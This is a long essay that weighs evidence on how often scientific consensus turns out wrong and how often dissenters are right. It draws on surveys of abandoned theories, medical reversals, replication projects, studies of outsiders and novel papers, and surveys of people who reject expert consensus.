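Scientists rarely throw away a whole theory. The French physicist Augustin Fresnel worked out equations for how much light a surface reflects and explained them by the ether. In 1900 the mathematician Henri Poincaré pointed out that the equations had survived in James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, although the explanation had changed completely. Someone who rejected Fresnel's whole theory in 1850 would therefore have been right about the ether but wrong about the equations. The philosopher Timothy Lyons later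 included Newton's mechanics in a list of failed theories, though engineers still use it to design bridges. Anyone who rejected Newton's mechanics in 1800 was strictly speaking correct, but would have made worse predictions than people who accepted it.

### A random sample of theories

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi tried to replace the hand-picked list with a random one. In 2013 he searched dictionaries of biology, chemistry and physics, and a companion to the history of science, for the word "theory". He collected 124 instances, drew 40 with a random number generator, and sorted them into theories that scientists accept, debate or have abandoned. *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015), a philosopher's blog post about Mizrahi's paper, reports that about 73% of the 40 theories were accepted and 15% were abandoned. If the debated theories also count as false, the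 share of false theories rises to 27%.

The sample of 40 theories is small, so finding 6 abandoned is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 29%. The philosopher Brad Wray called the results preliminary for this reason, and Mizrahi answered him with a second sample in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*. This time he searched for "entity" and "posit" as well as "theory", and drew 40 of 1,046 entries. He classed 32 as accepted, 5 as debated and 3 as abandoned.

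The second sample was drawn from a larger pool but is weaker evidence. Its accepted entries include "atom", "enzyme" and "oxidation", which aren't really theories that a contrarian might overturn. Mizrahi also counted jumping genes, pieces of DNA that move around the genome, as debated, though biologists have accepted them for decades.

A more serious problem, raised in the blog post, is that three of the four reference works describe present-day science and so may leave out theories that scientists have abandoned. Mizrahi noted that the dictionaries among them do have entries on phlogiston and caloric, but those are famous failures, and obscure ones are more likely to be missing. If the reference works mentioned every accepted or debated theory but only one in four abandoned theories, the 6 abandoned theories in the first sample would represent 24, and the abandoned share would be 24 out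 of 58, or 41%.

The post's writer also objected that there has been less time for contrary evidence to turn up against newer theories, and that philosophers who argue about the pessimistic induction usually have fundamental theories in mind. The writer thought that a good portion of the sampled theories were fundamental, but did not know how leaving out the rest would change the percentages.

### Whether the past resembles the present

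All these counts concern theories that scientists have had time to abandon, but a contrarian today needs to know how many current theories are false. In *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, Ludwig Fahrbach argued that the past is a poor guide because the evidence has grown so much. By his estimates, which Mizrahi quotes, scientists did half of all scientific work in the last 15 to 20 years and three quarters in the last 30 to 40. Scientists abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than 100 years ago, before they had done more than 5% of all scientific work to date.

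Wray objected that a scientist in 1900 could have said the same. If science grows at a steady exponential rate, half of all work is always recent, so in 1900 about half would have dated from the previous two decades. Yet within thirty years physicists had replaced much of their basic theory.

Fahrbach replied that the total amount of evidence matters, not only how recent it is. He argued that theories scientists later refuted had only moderate success at predicting observations, while the best current ones, such as the atomic theory of matter, evolution and the germ theory of disease, have had far more. The argument is convincing for his three examples, because chemists, physicists and biologists have tested them by unrelated methods. It is less convincing for a theory supported by thousands of papers that all rely on the same assumption, because more such papers would not reveal an error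 in that assumption. The argument also leaves out the many ordinary scientific claims that rest on a handful of studies.

### Treatments that failed a later test

Medicine has better data, because researchers can run trials of treatments that doctors already use. A medical reversal occurs when a randomised trial finds that an established practice is no better than an earlier or lesser one. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) looked for reversals in *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017.

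One review found 3,017 randomised trials of a medical practice, of which 1,373 tested something new and 1,644 tested practices already in use. Of the trials on established practices, 396 produced a reversal. That is 13% of all the trials but 24% of those on established practices. The 24% figure is the relevant one here, since doctors had not yet accepted the new treatments.

In one case, national guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots formed in 10.0% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who did not. Adverse events occurred in 5% of the patients with stockings and 1% of those without.

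Other reviews give quite different rates. Vinay Prasad, the senior author of the 2019 review, published an earlier one with different colleagues in 2013, covering a decade of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices*, 27% of the articles in the earlier review retested an established practice, and 40% of those (146 of about 360) found evidence for a reversal. The rate was much lower in cancer medicine. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* counts 64 reversals (13%) among 495 trials of established practices published in leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018.

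These percentages cover only the practices that researchers chose to test, so they don't measure the share of all medical practices that don't work. Researchers mostly test practices that some doctors already doubt, and nobody runs a trial to find out whether surgeons should stop severe bleeding. Leading journals may also prefer results that upset common practice. Suppose 50 of 1,000 established practices are worthless. If researchers test 25 of the worthless practices and 76 of the 950 good ones, they will find 25 reversals in 101 trials, a rate of about 25%, although only 5% of all the practices are worthless.

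The counts also include some doubtful reversals. In one trial, women invited to yearly mammograms from about age 40 had 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer than other women. The margin of error ran from 34% fewer deaths to 4% more, so Herrera-Perez and colleagues classed the trial as a reversal, though it hardly shows that screening is useless. In 2024 an official US panel went back to recommending mammograms from age 40. Another entry concerns vitamin A for newborns, but the World Health Organization had already said that the evidence was insufficient for a recommendation, so there was no settled consensus to reverse.

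The reversal rate falls from 24% to 13% if we count only the 209 reversals that a systematic review of other trials confirmed. It might rise again if someone reviewed the 78 practices that had no systematic review.

Medical researchers, not outsiders, found these errors by running trials. Of those trials, 64% had no industry funding and only 9% were funded by industry alone, although industry funded 35% to 49% of the trials registered in the United States from 2006 to 2014. A sceptic who said in 2003 that many treatments were useless was right, but could not have said which ones without the trials.

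### Single findings, and surprising ones

A published finding is a much weaker claim than an established treatment, because it may be new and most experts in the field may never have read it. The Open Science Collaboration, a group of psychologists, repeated 100 psychology studies and reported in 2015 that 36% of the replications produced a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals.

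The group also asked people to rate how surprising each original result was. The more surprising findings replicated less often (a correlation of about −0.24). The correlation would be about that size if 24% of the more surprising half of the studies had replicated, compared with 48% of the less surprising half.

One would expect a gap like this even if all the studies were equally careful. Suppose a typical experiment detects 80% of real effects and, when there is no effect, wrongly reports one 5% of the time. If half the hypotheses that researchers test are true, 94% of their positive results will be correct. If they test hypotheses that seem far-fetched, and only one in ten is true, 64% will be correct.

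A larger project has since covered more fields. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues (2026) repeated studies from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018, using samples large enough to detect effects of the original size almost every time. About 49% of the papers replicated, meaning the new result was statistically significant and followed the original pattern. The typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10.

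Success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education. However, the education figure comes from only 13 papers, and the differences between disciplines could easily be due to chance. The rate also depends on how success is defined, with 13 definitions giving results from 29% to 75%.

The evidence that surprising results are less likely to replicate still comes mainly from the 2015 study of psychology, which found a moderate effect. Tyner and colleagues did not test for this, though an early analysis of the same data found only modest correlations between replication and several other signs of credibility.

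A failed replication does not prove that the original claim was false, because the second experiment may have missed a real effect or differed from the first in some way that mattered. In *Evaluation of replication success*, López-Nicolás (2026) combined each original result with its replication, using methods that correct for bias in the original. Depending on the method, 59% to 81% of the pairs still gave evidence of some effect. One original study and one replication often contain too little information to settle whether an effect is real.

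In about 40% of the papers the replication result was not significant, and in about 10% it was significant in the opposite direction. A contrarian who doubted a randomly chosen finding would have had some support about half the time, but one who claimed the opposite was true would have had clear support only about a tenth of the time.

Weak findings also hurt contrarians who rely on them. People who want to overturn an accepted view often cite a surprising new study, and surprising studies are the least likely to hold up. High failure rates therefore favour people who doubt new results over those who use them to challenge old ones.

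Some areas have done much worse than the social sciences. *The Replication Crisis* (2013), an online survey of mostly older research, describes 52 correlations, mainly from the study of diet and health, that 12 randomised trials later tested. None of the 52 held up, and in 5 cases the trials found the opposite. The survey also describes candidate-gene research, in which scientists linked particular genes to traits such as intelligence or to psychiatric disorders. Much larger studies of the whole genome later found that nearly all the links were false. Particle physicists were also overconfident, but far less so than the gene researchers. Of 306 published estimates of the properties of particles, 7% lay outside a range that should have excluded only 2%.

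### When a whole field is wrong

Many specialists in candidate-gene research were wrong together, but the field was a small part of genetics, and geneticists themselves corrected the error. In *How Common Are Science Failures?*, on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander tried to count larger failures, in which a whole discipline rejected a truth that others were pointing out. He wanted to estimate how likely it was that climatologists were all wrong about global warming.

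For a mistake to count, it had to date from after 1900, concern a fundamental idea in its field, and be beyond dispute today. The correct view had to be well known at the time, with a large group, mostly outside the scientific establishment, advocating it for roughly the right reasons.

Alexander found three cases in which the consensus was wrong. One was Lysenkoism, the theory of heredity that the Soviet government imposed on its biologists. Its opponents lost their jobs and in some cases their freedom. Another was Freudian psychoanalysis, which dominated psychiatry from about 1930 to 1980. The third was behaviourism, which in its strongest form held that thoughts and emotions do not exist. He assumed that about 50 fields were as important as psychology and that each had room for about five such ideas in the past century, so three failures in 250 gave a rate of 1.2%. Adding three current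 ideas that he suspected were wrong raised the rate to 2.4%, and allowing for three more that he might have missed raised it to 3.6%.

Both the 250 and the number of failures are guesses. Alexander is a psychiatrist, and a reader pointed out that two of his three cases came from his own area, while the third was exceptionally famous. If psychology and psychiatry had ten major ideas between them, two failures would make a rate of 20%. Those fields may be unusually prone to error, or a chemist might know of failures in chemistry that Alexander had never heard of. His estimate could be several times too low, and readers couldn't tell from the essay.

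The criteria also deliberately exclude some errors. Geologists were wrong to reject continental drift, but its advocates were Wegener and a few specialists, not a large group of outsiders. Alexander's figure therefore underestimates how often a field's main idea is wrong. It is closer to an estimate of how often a popular movement is right when it opposes a whole science. In reply to a reader, Alexander wrote that educated amateurs seem to beat a united field much less often than one camp of experts beats another.

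### The rates compared

The estimates run from about 1% to 100%. Most of that range reflects the kind of claim, though the methods of counting also differ.

| Kind of claim | Share that failed | Source | Why the true rate may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central idea of a whole field, against outside critics | 1.2% to 3.6% | Slate Star Codex | The number of ideas is a guess, and unfamiliar fields may hide failures |
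| Published property of a particle | 7% outside a range that should miss 2% | *The Replication Crisis* | Most of these estimates were only slightly wrong |
| Theory in a reference work | 15%, or 27% with debated theories | Mizrahi, first sample | Reference works omit many abandoned theories |
| Established cancer treatment, retested | 13% | *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* | Researchers retest doubtful treatments |
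| Established medical practice, retested | 24% | Herrera-Perez and colleagues | Researchers retest doubtful practices, and other trials confirmed only about half the reversals |
| Single finding in the social sciences | 51% | Tyner and colleagues | Some failed replications missed real effects |
| Single finding in psychology | 64% | Open Science Collaboration | Some failed replications missed real effects |
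| Correlation from observational studies, mainly of diet | 100% of 52 | *The Replication Crisis* | The sample is small, and researchers chose which claims to test |

The discerning dissenter described earlier rejects half of the false claims and 2% of the true ones. If 3.6% of claims were false, 48% of those rejections would be correct, compared with 89% if 24% of claims were false. The difference is probably smaller in practice, because fields with many errors tend to have poor evidence, which makes it harder for anyone, including the dissenter, to tell which claims are false.

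Dissenters are more likely to be right when a claim rests on one study or a few small ones, when researchers have observed people but not run experiments, or when a practice spread before anyone tested it. Much nutrition research fits this description, as do older treatments that doctors adopted because they seemed biologically plausible. Dissenters are unlikely to be right when several independent methods agree, as they do about atoms, or when a mistake would quickly lead to a failed prediction.

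But in the fields with the highest failure rates, many specialists already distrust single findings, so a person who does the same is barely a contrarian. A bolder critic who names a different food as the real cause of a disease usually relies on the same kind of study as the claim they dispute. The trials supported the opposite conclusion for only 5 of the 52 correlations in the table.

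## Studies of outsiders and unusual ideas in science

Famous cases leave out most people who failed, so researchers have also studied larger samples, including fields that had lost a leading scientist, entries in prize contests and millions of published papers.

### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, not because they change their minds. If he was right, a field should change after the death of the person who dominated it. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this with 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still doing research.

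To define each scientist's field, they started with the papers the scientist had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. They used an algorithm from PubMed, a database of medical research, to find other papers on the same topic. The algorithm compares keywords, titles and abstracts, not citations or collaborations. Each starting paper and the papers related to it formed one subfield. For example, Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died in 2003, had published a paper on how yeast forms spores, and the algorithm found 72 related papers. The 452 scientists had 3,076 subfields in total, which contained an average of 76 papers each when the scientist died.

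A subfield may grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to a death, so Azoulay and colleagues needed a comparison group. For each starting paper, they found papers from the same journal and year by eminent scientists who had not died. They kept those with a similar number of authors and citations and a senior author of similar age. This gave them 31,142 comparison subfields, which had followed the same path as the subfields that lost a scientist until the deaths.

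After a scientist died, their former co-authors published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group, while everyone else published 8.6% more. In the raw averages, output was already falling in both groups, and the newcomers slowed the fall. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise.

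Most of the newcomers were experienced scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions, drawing on newer research and on sources from outside the subfield. Azoulay and colleagues could identify only authors who taught at American medical schools or had grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so every outsider they could trace was a professional scientist.

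The stars do not seem to have kept these people out deliberately. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on NIH panels that judge grant applications, and three edited journals. But more newcomers arrived after the deaths of more eminent stars, with an increase of about 13% where the star had more citations than the median and 4% where the star had fewer. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Fewer newcomers arrived where the star's co-authors held influential positions or the field was close-knit, though several of these differences could be due to chance.

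This is good evidence that one person's prominence can keep useful work out of a field, as one would expect if groups benefit from members who think differently. It is much weaker evidence for Planck's claim, because the newcomers' papers did not necessarily contradict what the field believed. Azoulay and colleagues found that later researchers who cited these papers mostly kept citing the earlier work too, which suggests that the new ideas had mostly not replaced the old.

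### Problems that companies could not solve

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a reliable way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the judges, insisted that only astronomical methods could work. John Harrison, a little-known carpenter and clockmaker from Yorkshire, solved the problem with a clock. In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) used this story to introduce their study of a modern version of the contest, in which they could also count the unsuccessful entrants.

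The drug company Eli Lilly founded InnoCentive, a website where companies post scientific problems and offer cash prizes for solutions. Jeppesen and Lakhani studied 166 problems from 26 companies. The companies' own scientists had failed to solve most of them, in some cases after years of work. The prizes averaged about $30,000. Anyone could enter, and the companies judged the entries without knowing who had sent them.

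| Stage | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Registered on the site | Up to 80,000 |
| Opened the full description of at least one problem | 14,659 |
| Submitted at least one solution | 993 |
| Won a prize | 59 |

Entrants solved 49 of the 166 problems, or about 30%, which is impressive given that the companies' own scientists had mostly failed. But only 75 of the roughly 1,640 submissions, an average of 9.9 per problem, won prizes, so about 95% failed. Even on the 49 solved problems, about 91% of submissions failed.

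The companies lost little money on failures because they paid only for solutions that worked, but entrants put in a good deal of time. In a survey, winners reported spending about 112 hours on their entries and losers about 33. If those averages hold for all the submissions, entrants spent some 61,000 hours, most of them worked by people who earned nothing. That is about 800 hours, or five months of full-time work, for each winning solution.

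Jeppesen and Lakhani also asked entrants to rate how far the problem lay from their own expertise, from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it), and 320 people gave complete answers. The odds of winning rose by 3.3% with each step away from the entrant's field. The estimate is shaky, partly because only 39 of the 320 were winners. Its size was significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard, and the relationship weakened when they left out people who had entered as teams. Entrants also rated the distance after they had competed, so winners may have remembered the problem as more foreign than it was.

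Women who entered were also more likely to win than men. Jeppesen and Lakhani suggested that women may approach problems differently because the scientific establishment has often excluded them from its center. But women were less likely to enter, so those who did may have been surer of their solutions. Only seven winners in the survey were women, too few to decide between the explanations.

Unlike the lone amateur of popular stories, about 65% of these outsiders had doctorates, and another 19% had other advanced degrees. People with a few scientific interests did better than those with many. *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* (Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2007), an earlier analysis of the same contests, describes a company that could not interpret an odd result in a drug study, even after consulting leading toxicologists. A specialist in the structure of protein crystals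 solved the problem within weeks, using methods common in her field. Nearly three quarters of the winners likewise built on solutions that they or others had already developed.

Lakhani and colleagues found that a problem was more likely to be solved if it attracted entrants with a wider variety of interests. After they controlled for variety, the number of submissions made no detectable difference. This fits the example of the ten checkers, since an eleventh person with the same training adds little.

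The contests favoured outsiders, however, because companies usually posted a problem only after their own experts had failed. On an ordinary chemistry problem, the company's chemists would probably do better than a crystallographer. Jeppesen and Lakhani also acknowledged that companies may have preferred solutions that looked unlike their own failed attempts. The winners seldom disputed a consensus, since the company usually had no answer to dispute.

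### Unusual combinations of sources

Surveys can't cover millions of papers, so researchers who want a larger sample look at what each paper cites. A paper that cites journals from fields that are rarely cited together probably combines ideas in an unusual way.

Uzzi et al. (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, applied this idea to 17.9 million papers. They counted how often each pair of journals appeared in the same reference list, then shuffled the citations at random to see how often the pair would appear together by chance. In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* appeared with *Experientia* far more often than expected by chance and with *Life Sciences* far less often.

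They gave each paper two scores. One described its typical pair of journals, and the other described the more unusual pairs in its list. They called a paper a hit if it ranked in the top 5% for citations eight years after publication. The description of *SciSciNet*, a large open database of research papers, includes a repeat of the analysis on different data:

| Journals cited together | Hits, Uzzi et al. | Hits, *SciSciNet* |
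|---|---|---|
| Mostly conventional pairs, with some unusual ones | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Mostly conventional pairs, without unusual ones | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| Less conventional pairs, with some unusual ones | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| Less conventional pairs, without unusual ones | 2.1% | 3.6% |

In both analyses, papers that added a few unusual combinations to a conventional base did best. Only about 7% of the papers that Uzzi et al. examined were of this kind. Convention without novelty did slightly better than novelty without convention in the original analysis, but clearly worse in the repeat. The repeat used a different threshold for an unusual pair, counted citations over ten years and compared papers only with others in the same field and year. Any of these differences could explain the change.

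The stable part of the result offers more support to dissenters who agree with a field on most things and depart from it on one or two than to those who want to rebuild the field from scratch. But even among papers with the best mixture, more than 90% were not hits.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, used a stricter definition. They looked in each paper's references for pairs of journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant fields. One high-scoring paper described a microscope that photographs the surface of a block of brain tissue, shaves off a thin slice and photographs the next layer. It was the first to cite a materials journal together with neuroscience journals, and its method helped other scientists trace the connections between nerve cells.

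They applied the measure to 661,643 papers published in 2001. Some 89% contained no new pair. They classed the top 1% in each field as highly novel and followed the citations for 15 years. Compared with papers that had no new pairs, highly novel papers differed in several ways:

- Their odds of reaching the top 1% for citations were 57% higher.
- Their odds of falling into the bottom 10% were 15% higher.
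- Their citation counts were 18% more spread out.

One would expect this pattern if unusual ideas are a gamble, with more great successes and more complete failures. But the gains are easy to exaggerate. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of reaching the top 1%, odds that are 57% higher raise the chance to about 1.6%, so more than 98 of every 100 highly novel papers would still not reach it.

Highly novel papers were also slow to gain recognition. In the first two years, their odds of being among the most cited were about a quarter lower than those of ordinary papers, and they were higher only from the fourth year. Most of their success came from other fields. They had nearly twice the odds of being among the papers most cited by other fields, but did no better than ordinary papers in their own.

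Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that established researchers resist new approaches. But a field's own specialists may have judged the papers correctly, while outsiders found them useful for other purposes or were less able to see their faults. The citation counts fit both explanations. Wang and colleagues acknowledged having no independent measure of a paper's quality, though they thought quality alone could hardly explain why novel papers started slowly and later did so well.

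Their definition also excluded some failures, because a new pair counted as novel only if another paper used it within the next three years. They got similar results without this rule. Several of their findings did not hold in the social sciences and humanities, possibly because the database covers those subjects poorly.

### Scientists who publish far from home

An unusual reference list does not show whether a paper's authors were outsiders. Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, also examined authors' earlier work. They built a statistical model that learned from past papers which topics and which journals tend to appear together. A new paper counted as more surprising if the model gave its combination a lower probability. They used nearly 20 million biomedical papers, about 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million patents.

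Shi and Evans counted a paper as a hit if it was in the top 10% for citations in its year. Nearly half of the biomedical papers that combined both topics and journals in the most surprising ways were hits. They then compared three sources of surprise: authors with unusually varied careers, teams with an unusual mixture of fields, and "expeditions", in which scientists publish in a journal far from their usual field. Expeditions had the strongest link with success. Papers from the most distant expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to become hits. Shi and Evans found no such advantage among patents, perhaps because inventors so often borrow from distant fields.

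The figure for expeditions is the most favourable to outsiders in any of these studies, but it covers only papers that journals accepted, and editors may well demand more of outsiders. Suppose insiders and outsiders each submit 1,000 manuscripts, and journals accept half of the insiders' and a tenth of the outsiders'. If 5% of the insiders' published papers become hits, compared with 15% of the outsiders', a published paper by an outsider is three times as likely to be a hit. But the insiders produce 25 hits and the outsiders only 15.

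Shi and Evans recognised this problem. They wanted to test their model on rejected papers, but most are inaccessible, and they expected the link between surprise and success to depend on sceptical reviewers. They also called for experiments to find out whether expeditions cause advances. Scientists may travel to a distant field mainly when they already have an unusually good idea for it, in which case sending more of them would not produce more hits.

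### New is not the same as contrary

Someone can combine ideas in a new way without disagreeing with anybody. Shi and Evans mention a paper that introduced a computer program for searching databases of proteins and DNA. The paper ranked higher than 97% of papers for its surprising mixture of fields, and it is one of the 15 most cited papers of all time. Biologists could use the program without giving up any of their beliefs.

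A paper can also contradict nearly everyone without looking novel. If a paper denied that HIV causes AIDS but cited only standard virology journals, in combinations that hundreds of virologists had used before, all the measures based on reference lists would class it as conventional.

Novelty and dissent overlap somewhat. Shi and Evans looked at Faculty Opinions, a service where scientists recommend and label papers in their areas. Papers that drew on a surprising mixture of fields were especially likely to be labeled "controversial", but also "interesting hypothesis" and "technical advance". *Is novel research worth doing?*, a study of peer review at 49 journals, found that readers tend to agree with Uzzi et al.'s measure about which papers are novel, so it is a reasonable measure of novelty, though not of disagreement.

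These studies therefore cannot provide a dissenter's hit rate or false-alarm rate. Measuring those rates would require recording which accepted claims each author disputed and then finding out which of the claims were false. The reviews of medical reversals identified which accepted claims about treatments were false, but they did not record who had objected before the trials began.

### Influence and truth

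Four of the five main studies, all but the one on prize contests, measure success at least partly by citations. A citation shows that a later author thought a paper worth mentioning, possibly because it was wrong. Anyone refuting Pauling's work on vitamin C and cancer, for example, would normally have cited it. *Scientific collaboration, research funding, and novelty in scientific knowledge* likewise treats citations as a measure of a paper's impact, not its quality. According to *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* (2026), citation counts also vary between fields and with social and institutional pressures.

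Surprising papers may be more influential but less likely to be true. In the Open Science Collaboration's study of psychology, more surprising findings were less likely to replicate, while Shi and Evans found that more surprising papers attract more citations. The two studies measured surprise differently. The psychologists asked people how surprising a finding was, and Shi and Evans calculated how unlikely a combination of topics or journals was. But if the two kinds of surprise often go together, some of the outsiders' and innovators' success in these studies is attention to false claims.

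Nobel Prizes may be a better guide, because committees often wait decades to see whether a discovery lasts. Shi and Evans found that prize-winning papers in medicine combined topics in surprising ways but drew on a less surprising mixture of fields than the average paper. They attributed the less surprising mixture to conservative committees, which reward work that their own discipline recognises. It could also mean that borrowing from distant fields brings attention more reliably than it brings lasting discoveries.

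The InnoCentive contests come closest to measuring whether people were right. Each company set its requirements in advance and paid only for solutions that met them, and for 58% of the problems, entrants had to show by experiment that their solutions worked. By this more demanding test, entrants from distant fields had only a slight and uncertain advantage over the others, and about 19 in 20 submissions failed.

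## Surveys of people who reject expert consensus

Surveys can show which accepted claims a person disputes, unlike databases of papers. In 2022 Nick Light, a marketing researcher at Portland State University, and four colleagues published five studies of Americans who disagree with scientists. The studies measured how much these people knew and how much they thought they knew.

In the first two studies described in *Science opponents believe their knowledge ranks among the highest* (Dolan, 2022), 3,249 adults each gave an opinion on one randomly assigned issue: climate change, genetically modified food, nuclear power, vaccination, evolution, the Big Bang or homeopathy. They rated their own understanding of the issue on a seven-point scale from "vague" to "thorough", then answered 34 true-or-false questions about science in general, such as whether all insects have eight legs.

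In a 2022 study by Nicholas Light and colleagues, people who opposed the scientific consensus on an issue more strongly tended to think they understood it better but scored lower on a knowledge quiz. Philip Fernbach, a co-author of the study, had reported the same pattern among opponents of genetically modified food in 2019.

In the third study, 1,173 people could bet money that they would score above average on the quiz, and opponents of the consensus tended to earn less. The last two studies were about COVID-19. In July 2020, before any vaccine was available to the public, 501 people said whether they would take one. Those who were more opposed claimed to better understand how a vaccine would work, but did worse on a quiz about science and the virus. A survey of 695 people about policies to limit the spread of the virus gave similar results, even after the researchers controlled for political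 identity.

Light says in Portland State University's *Overconfidence bolsters anti-scientific views, new PSU study finds* that the pattern was missing for three of the eight issues: climate change, evolution and the Big Bang. Brown University's *People who disagree with scientists often overestimate their own scientific knowledge* (2022) gives the opposite impression by naming climate change and the Big Bang as examples of the pattern. Light suggested that people whose political or religious group feels strongly about an issue may not think much about their own knowledge of it.

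### Are opponents really overconfident?

People who have no idea how well they did on a test will seem to overrate themselves if they did badly. McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026), in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, illustrate this with a survey of 2,043 hospital visitors who took a quiz about COVID-19. The bottom quarter got about 35% right and the top quarter about 55%, but people at every level rated their knowledge at about 7 out of 10. Subtracting the scores from the ratings makes the bottom quarter look overconfident by 35 points and the top quarter by 15. When the visitors said how sure they were of each answer, those who knew least were also the least sure.

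McIntosh and colleagues used this second method with 537 British adults in January 2022. People who were more sceptical about COVID-19 knew less, but were slightly less confident in their answers (a correlation of −0.12). However, 93% of the sample had been vaccinated and only two people had strongly sceptical views, so the study offers little evidence about the extreme opponents who interested Light.

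The criticism is most damaging to studies that subtract a test score from a self-rating. Light and his colleagues also found that self-ratings rose with opposition, which would not happen if everyone gave the same rating. But they asked people to rate their understanding of one issue and then tested them on science in general. Someone who has read many books on homeopathy may sincerely claim to understand it and still not know which planet is closest to the Sun. The betting study avoids this problem because people bet on the quiz itself. Even so, people who know less will lose more bets if they are as willing to bet as everyone else, so low earnings alone do not prove overconfidence.

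Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues (2023), in *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, surveyed more than 2,000 randomly chosen British adults about genetics. People with strong views for or against science rated their understanding highest, but only the strongest supporters had the knowledge to match. Earlier scales used by Light and Fernbach ended at "no opposition", so they grouped enthusiasts with people who didn't care. Part of what Light and Fernbach found may therefore be a feature of strong opinions in general.

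Other surveys differ on who is overconfident. *Intermediate levels of scientific knowledge are associated with overconfidence and negative attitudes* (2023) reports that people with intermediate knowledge were the most overconfident and had the least positive attitudes to science. In *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food*, people who thought they knew more were more likely to accept the scientific view of both modified food and global warming. The evidence that opponents know less is stronger than the evidence that they are more confident, but there are exceptions. In the same survey of views on modified food and global warming, people who actually knew more about global warming were less likely to accept that humans cause it.

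### Wrong by design

Light and his colleagues chose issues on which the scientific consensus is well supported, so anyone who disagreed counted as wrong. That is reasonable in a study of why people reject good science, but the results cannot show how often dissenters are right. A survey that contains only true claims can measure how often dissenters reject a true claim (their false-alarm rate), but not how often they catch a false one (their hit rate).

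Suppose experts accept 100 claims, 10 of which are false, and a survey asks about eight of the true ones. One person accepts all 100 claims. Another rejects the 10 false claims and 9 of the 90 true ones. The second person is right on 91 claims and the first on 90, but the second will probably score lower on the survey.

Some surveys also test people's knowledge by asking about the disputed claim itself. McIntosh and colleagues describe one that found opponents of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine knew little about autism. The test asked whether the vaccine causes autism, so most people who believed that it does would have answered that question wrong by definition.

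Not every opinion in these surveys is a factual error. A person can oppose nuclear power because it is expensive. Fonseca and colleagues identified negative attitudes partly by whether people agreed that many claims about the benefits of genetic science are greatly exaggerated. Geneticists who remember how many candidate-gene findings failed to replicate might well agree with that statement.

The surveys sampled the public, and most respondents were presumably outsiders to the subject. The results show that the typical member of the public who rejects a well-founded consensus knows less than average, but they don't show what to expect from a scientist who rejects one. Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist who denied that HIV causes AIDS, could easily have answered a quiz question about whether COVID-19 is a kind of bacteria.

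### The contrarian cluster

Each person in Light's first two studies gave an opinion on only one issue, so the data cannot show whether people who reject one consensus tend to reject others. Eliezer Yudkowsky guessed in *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* (2009) that they do, because some lasting traits make people willing to state unpopular views. If so, someone who thinks that explosives brought down the World Trade Center is more likely than average to believe in homeopathy. He called this tendency a general contrarian factor and admitted that he could cite no experiment to support it. He expected it to have limits, since a person with extreme left-wing views is unlikely to hold extreme right-wing ones. He said he would be proved wrong if contrarian ideas turned out to form separate ideological groups that do not correlate with each other.

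The best evidence comes from research on conspiracy theories. *Denialist vs. warmist climate change conspiracy beliefs* sums up many studies in which people who believed one such theory were more likely to believe others. The review *Conspiracy Theories* describes an experiment in which psychologists invented a theory about the energy drink Red Bull, including a claim that rats had grown wings after drinking it. Among 281 Austrians, the strongest predictor of believing the invented theory was believing existing ones. Nobody could have heard the invented theory before, so the result suggests a general readiness to believe conspiracy theories.

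Politics limits how much contrarian beliefs cluster, as Yudkowsky expected. The same review reports that Americans who think President Bush ordered the attacks of 11 September 2001 tend to be liberals.

Opposition to a particular technology is much less general. In the British survey, 105 people strongly disagreed that the benefits of genetically modified food outweigh its dangers. Of these, 13 also gave the most negative answer to at least one of two general questions about genetic science, compared with about 3 expected by chance. The other 92 were not strongly negative about genetics as a whole, and most of them would not count as contrarians.

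### Believing theories that contradict each other

If people believe whatever contradicts the official account, they may accept several alternatives that cannot all be true. Wood, Douglas and Sutton (2012) found signs of this in *Dead and alive*. Among 137 people, those who believed more strongly that Princess Diana had faked her own death also believed more strongly that someone had murdered her. In a second study of 102 people, those who believed more strongly that Osama bin Laden was already dead when American forces raided his house also believed more strongly that he was still alive. Psychologists often explain such results by a general distrust of authority, which makes any rival to the official story attractive.

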